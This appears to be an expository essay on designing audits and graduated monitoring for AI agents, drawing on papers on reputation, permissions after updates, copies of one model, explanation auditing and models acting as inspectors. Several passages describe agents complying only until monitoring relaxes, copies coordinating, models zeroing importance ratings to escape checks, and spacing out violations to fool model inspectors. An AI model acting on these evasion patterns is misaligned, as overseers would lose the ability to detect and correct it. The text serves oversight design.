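The future of its current identity is also worth less to an agent that can start again under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents that sell services in online markets where new identities are easy to obtain. A better reputation brings an agent more business, but also gives it access to more of other people's money.

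Suppose an agent earns a 6% fee on the business it handles and could steal 70% of one period's business. If its reputation changes slowly and the discount factor δ is 0.9, staying honest forever is worth 0.06/0.1 = 60% of one period's business, which is less than the theft. More business then makes stealing more tempting. If δ is 0.95, staying honest is worth 120%, and a growing reputation strengthens the reason to do so. A good record can therefore make an agent more or less dangerous, depending on how much it can steal at once compared with what it would earn by staying honest.

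A deposit can make honesty worth more than theft. If the agent forfeits 20% of the period's business when it steals, theft is worth only 50%. If tying up the deposit costs 3% of its value per period, the value of honesty falls from 60% to 54%, which is still more than theft is worth. Gatta and colleagues find that larger deposits also reduce the effort honest agents put into quality, so they recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft.

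They also show that an agent is more tempted to steal if it can keep part of its old record. Forcing it to start from nothing is a stronger deterrent, provided that rebuilding a reputation takes time. In the running example, if a demoted agent can return under a new name after a trial of five periods, its permanent demotion becomes a five-period suspension, and the required audit rate rises from 11.8% to 17.1%. If the new name also lets it escape the penalty of 40, the required rate is 54%.

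### New versions

A firm's record can mislead after a change of owner. An AI agent can change far more often, because its operator may replace the model, add a tool or let the agent rewrite its own instructions. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask when an agent should keep a permission after such a change.

One of their examples is a coding agent with permission to investigate a failed test. The agent might later store untrusted text as a rule for future work, or hand the next stage to a second agent. If the permission continues, the changed agent inherits access that the user granted to its predecessor. The risk can rise even if the agent stays the same, because the same permissions have greater consequences when it moves from editing code to releasing it.

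Zhang and Zhang propose two limits. The user lists in advance the kinds of change that leave a permission in force, and any other change suspends it. The user also sets a ceiling on what the agent can ever do under that permission. Good performance can earn the agent more freedom below the ceiling, but only the user can raise the ceiling. They propose these limits because the agent often produces the evidence of its own success, such as test results and task histories. If that evidence could expand the agent's permissions without limit, the agent would be helping to decide its own permissions.

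The ceiling helps meet the compliance condition by capping what the agent stands to gain, which an inspector can do even when it can't be sure what the agent stands to lose. A ceiling doesn't make the agent trustworthy, and the guarantee fails if the agent can bypass the monitor.

Starting a new trial after every update is cautious, but it may leave an agent too little time to graduate. Weber and Taneja's rule compares windows three apart, so an agent needs at least four windows of results. Under this policy, an operator that updates its agent more often than that would never promote it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* instead counts old observations towards promotion only if they still apply to the system in its new state.

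### Many copies of one agent

An operator can run hundreds of copies of a model, and copies that share weights and instructions may behave alike, so one detected violation could be evidence about all of them.

This can greatly reduce the auditing needed for deterrence. Suppose 100 copies would all violate in the same period, and a single catch makes every copy incur the penalty and lose its status. Each copy gains 10 and risks 85, so the chance of at least one catch has to reach 11.8%, which takes an audit rate of about 0.13% per copy. But if the agents do not care about the loss, an average of about 850 violations will occur at that rate before the first catch.

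Clean records are weaker evidence when the agents are copies of the same model. A hundred copies with 20 clean periods each provide 2,000 observations of how often the model makes mistakes on ordinary work. But if all of them plan to follow the rules only until they graduate to lighter monitoring, their records provide no more evidence about that plan than one copy's record does. Copies can also come to behave differently as they acquire different memories and tools, so a violation by one doesn't always justify demoting the rest.

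Most inspection models assume that agents choose separately. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study the more pessimistic case in which a whole population settles on whichever equilibrium is worst for the inspector. Their examples are people claiming benefits or loans, but the assumption also suits copies of an AI agent that might coordinate. In von Stengel's leadership game, an announced audit rate of exactly 25% leaves the agent indifferent, and it complies. If it violates instead, as an adversarial agent would, the inspector has to audit at a rate above 25%. No such rate is optimal, because a slightly lower one, still above 25%, would also secure compliance with less auditing. Das and colleagues prove that an exactly optimal policy can fail to exist for this kind of reason, and give a fast method for finding a nearly optimal one.

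They also show that adjusting audit rates to the current mix of claims has no advantage under certain assumptions. One is that no single agent can noticeably change the mix. A few large groups of identical copies would violate that assumption. The game is also played only once, so an inspector can't use the result to decide whether to consider an agent's past record.

### Can the inspector read the agent's reasons?

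A restaurant inspector can check the kitchen but cannot read the owner's plans. An inspector of AI agents might be able to, because language models often write out their reasoning before they act. If that reasoning showed a plan to behave well only until monitoring is relaxed, the inspector would not have to rely on a clean record, and could tell strategic agents from honest ones even under full monitoring, when both behave well. This does not work if a model reaches its answer without writing out its reasoning.

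A model's account of its reasons can also be wrong, and the inspector's method of checking can make the account less accurate. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question had influenced the answer. To check a rating, a verifier changed that part three times and counted how often the answer changed. The score fell with the square of the difference between the rating and the test result.

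Testing every part takes a lot of work, so the verifier has to choose which parts to check. One natural rule, checking only the parts that the model rated as important, rewards the model for hiding what influenced it. Suppose changing a certain part alters the answer half the time. If the model truthfully rates that part 0.5, the verifier checks it, and the model loses 0.083 on average because the result of three tests can never be exactly 0.5. If the model rates the part zero, it loses nothing because the verifier doesn't check it.

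Zhang and colleagues first calculated the best reports for a synthetic agent whose only goal is a high score, using 4,000 cases from four sets of test questions. When audits followed the ratings, the agent lowered its reports for 37% of the parts to zero and reported the other 63% truthfully. When audits ignored the ratings, it reported everything truthfully. Reserving 10% of the audit budget for checks that ignored the ratings restored truthful reporting for about 98% of parts.

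The 10% figure depends on how often each part changes the answer and how many times each part is tested. By the paper's formula, if every part changes the answer half the time, truthful reporting beats hiding everything only when the reserved share exceeds 25%. With ten tests per part instead of three, the threshold is about 9%, because chance then lowers honest ratings less. More accurate checks can therefore make up for fewer random ones.

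The team then tested five Qwen and DeepSeek models. Given a list of possible reports with the expected reward for each, the models almost always chose to suppress under the first audit rule and to be truthful under the second. But they were instructed to pick the highest reward, so this mostly shows that they can find the highest value in a list. When they had to work out the rewards from a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less. In 20-round games with a running score, the two strongest models did suppress more when audits depended on their ratings, and the difference appeared early.

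The experiment supports random checks that an agent can't influence, for the same reason that targeted inspections need a random component. In one case, a model read about two job candidates and answered that the man was good at maths. Changing the identity details changed the answer. The model had given identity zero importance, so a verifier that used the model's ratings to choose what to check would never have checked identity.

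### When the inspector is a language model

AI agents increasingly check one another, so graduated monitoring can arise without anyone designing it. Chen measured this in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) with a game in which four agents each know one part of a four-part password they need to escape. Checking another agent's part costs a coin, and proposing a wrong password is fatal. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script.

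The table shows the average number of checks per game. In the first column, the models remembered nothing from earlier games.

| Model | No memory | Teammate always reliable | Teammate failed once, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
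| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60–85% when the scripted teammate was reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already rarely checked that teammate, stopped altogether. Checking less was sensible here because the teammate was not scripted to exploit it. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely reduced its checks and did badly, since the game eliminates an agent at random whenever nobody proposes a password.

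The models' reaction to failures would be easier for a strategic agent to exploit, because it could space out its violations. After a teammate failed in two adjacent games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate. When the two failures were far apart, it aimed only 24% there, about the same as for a teammate that had never failed. An organisation that uses models as inspectors should therefore set a minimum audit rate in the software around them, rather than let each model decide from its impression of its teammates.

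### If most failures are mistakes

One objection to treating AI agents as strategic is that most of their failures may be errors. Several results above fit that view. Su's models didn't respond to talk of incentives, and the models in the audit experiment exploited the rule much less when nobody spelled out the rewards. Zhang and colleagues also describe a model that named one paragraph as the basis for its answer, although changing any of the ten paragraphs changed the answer. They attribute this to mistaken introspection, in which case the model wasn't necessarily hiding its reasons.

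If the objection is right, much of the advice changes. An agent that makes honest mistakes makes them while the inspector watches, so a trial under full monitoring is informative, and a longer one is better. Fifty outputs without an error rule out an error rate above about 6% with 95% confidence, as long as later tasks resemble the earlier ones. Dodge's original guarantee applies again, because the agent isn't timing its defects to avoid inspection. Penalties achieve little, and the inspector should spend the money on finding and correcting the cause of the mistakes. It can also concentrate its checks on difficult tasks without worrying that the agent will misbehave on the easy ones.

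The weak point is the condition that later tasks resemble those in the trial. When Weber and Taneja moved their system to a new topic, its average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, but its score for giving clear, realistic next steps was only 0.770. An agent can therefore pass a long trial honestly and fail soon afterwards because its work has changed. Promotion makes this more likely, since wider permissions bring tasks that the trial didn't include.

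Random checks after promotion catch both mistakes and strategic violations, but the rate depends on which the inspector expects. For mistakes, the inspector needs to check often enough to notice a change in the error rate before much harm is done, and it can check more often after an update or a new type of task. For strategic violations, it needs a rate that the agent can't influence or predict. An inspector that doesn't know which to expect can start with the higher of the two rates and use the results to learn which kind of failure occurs.
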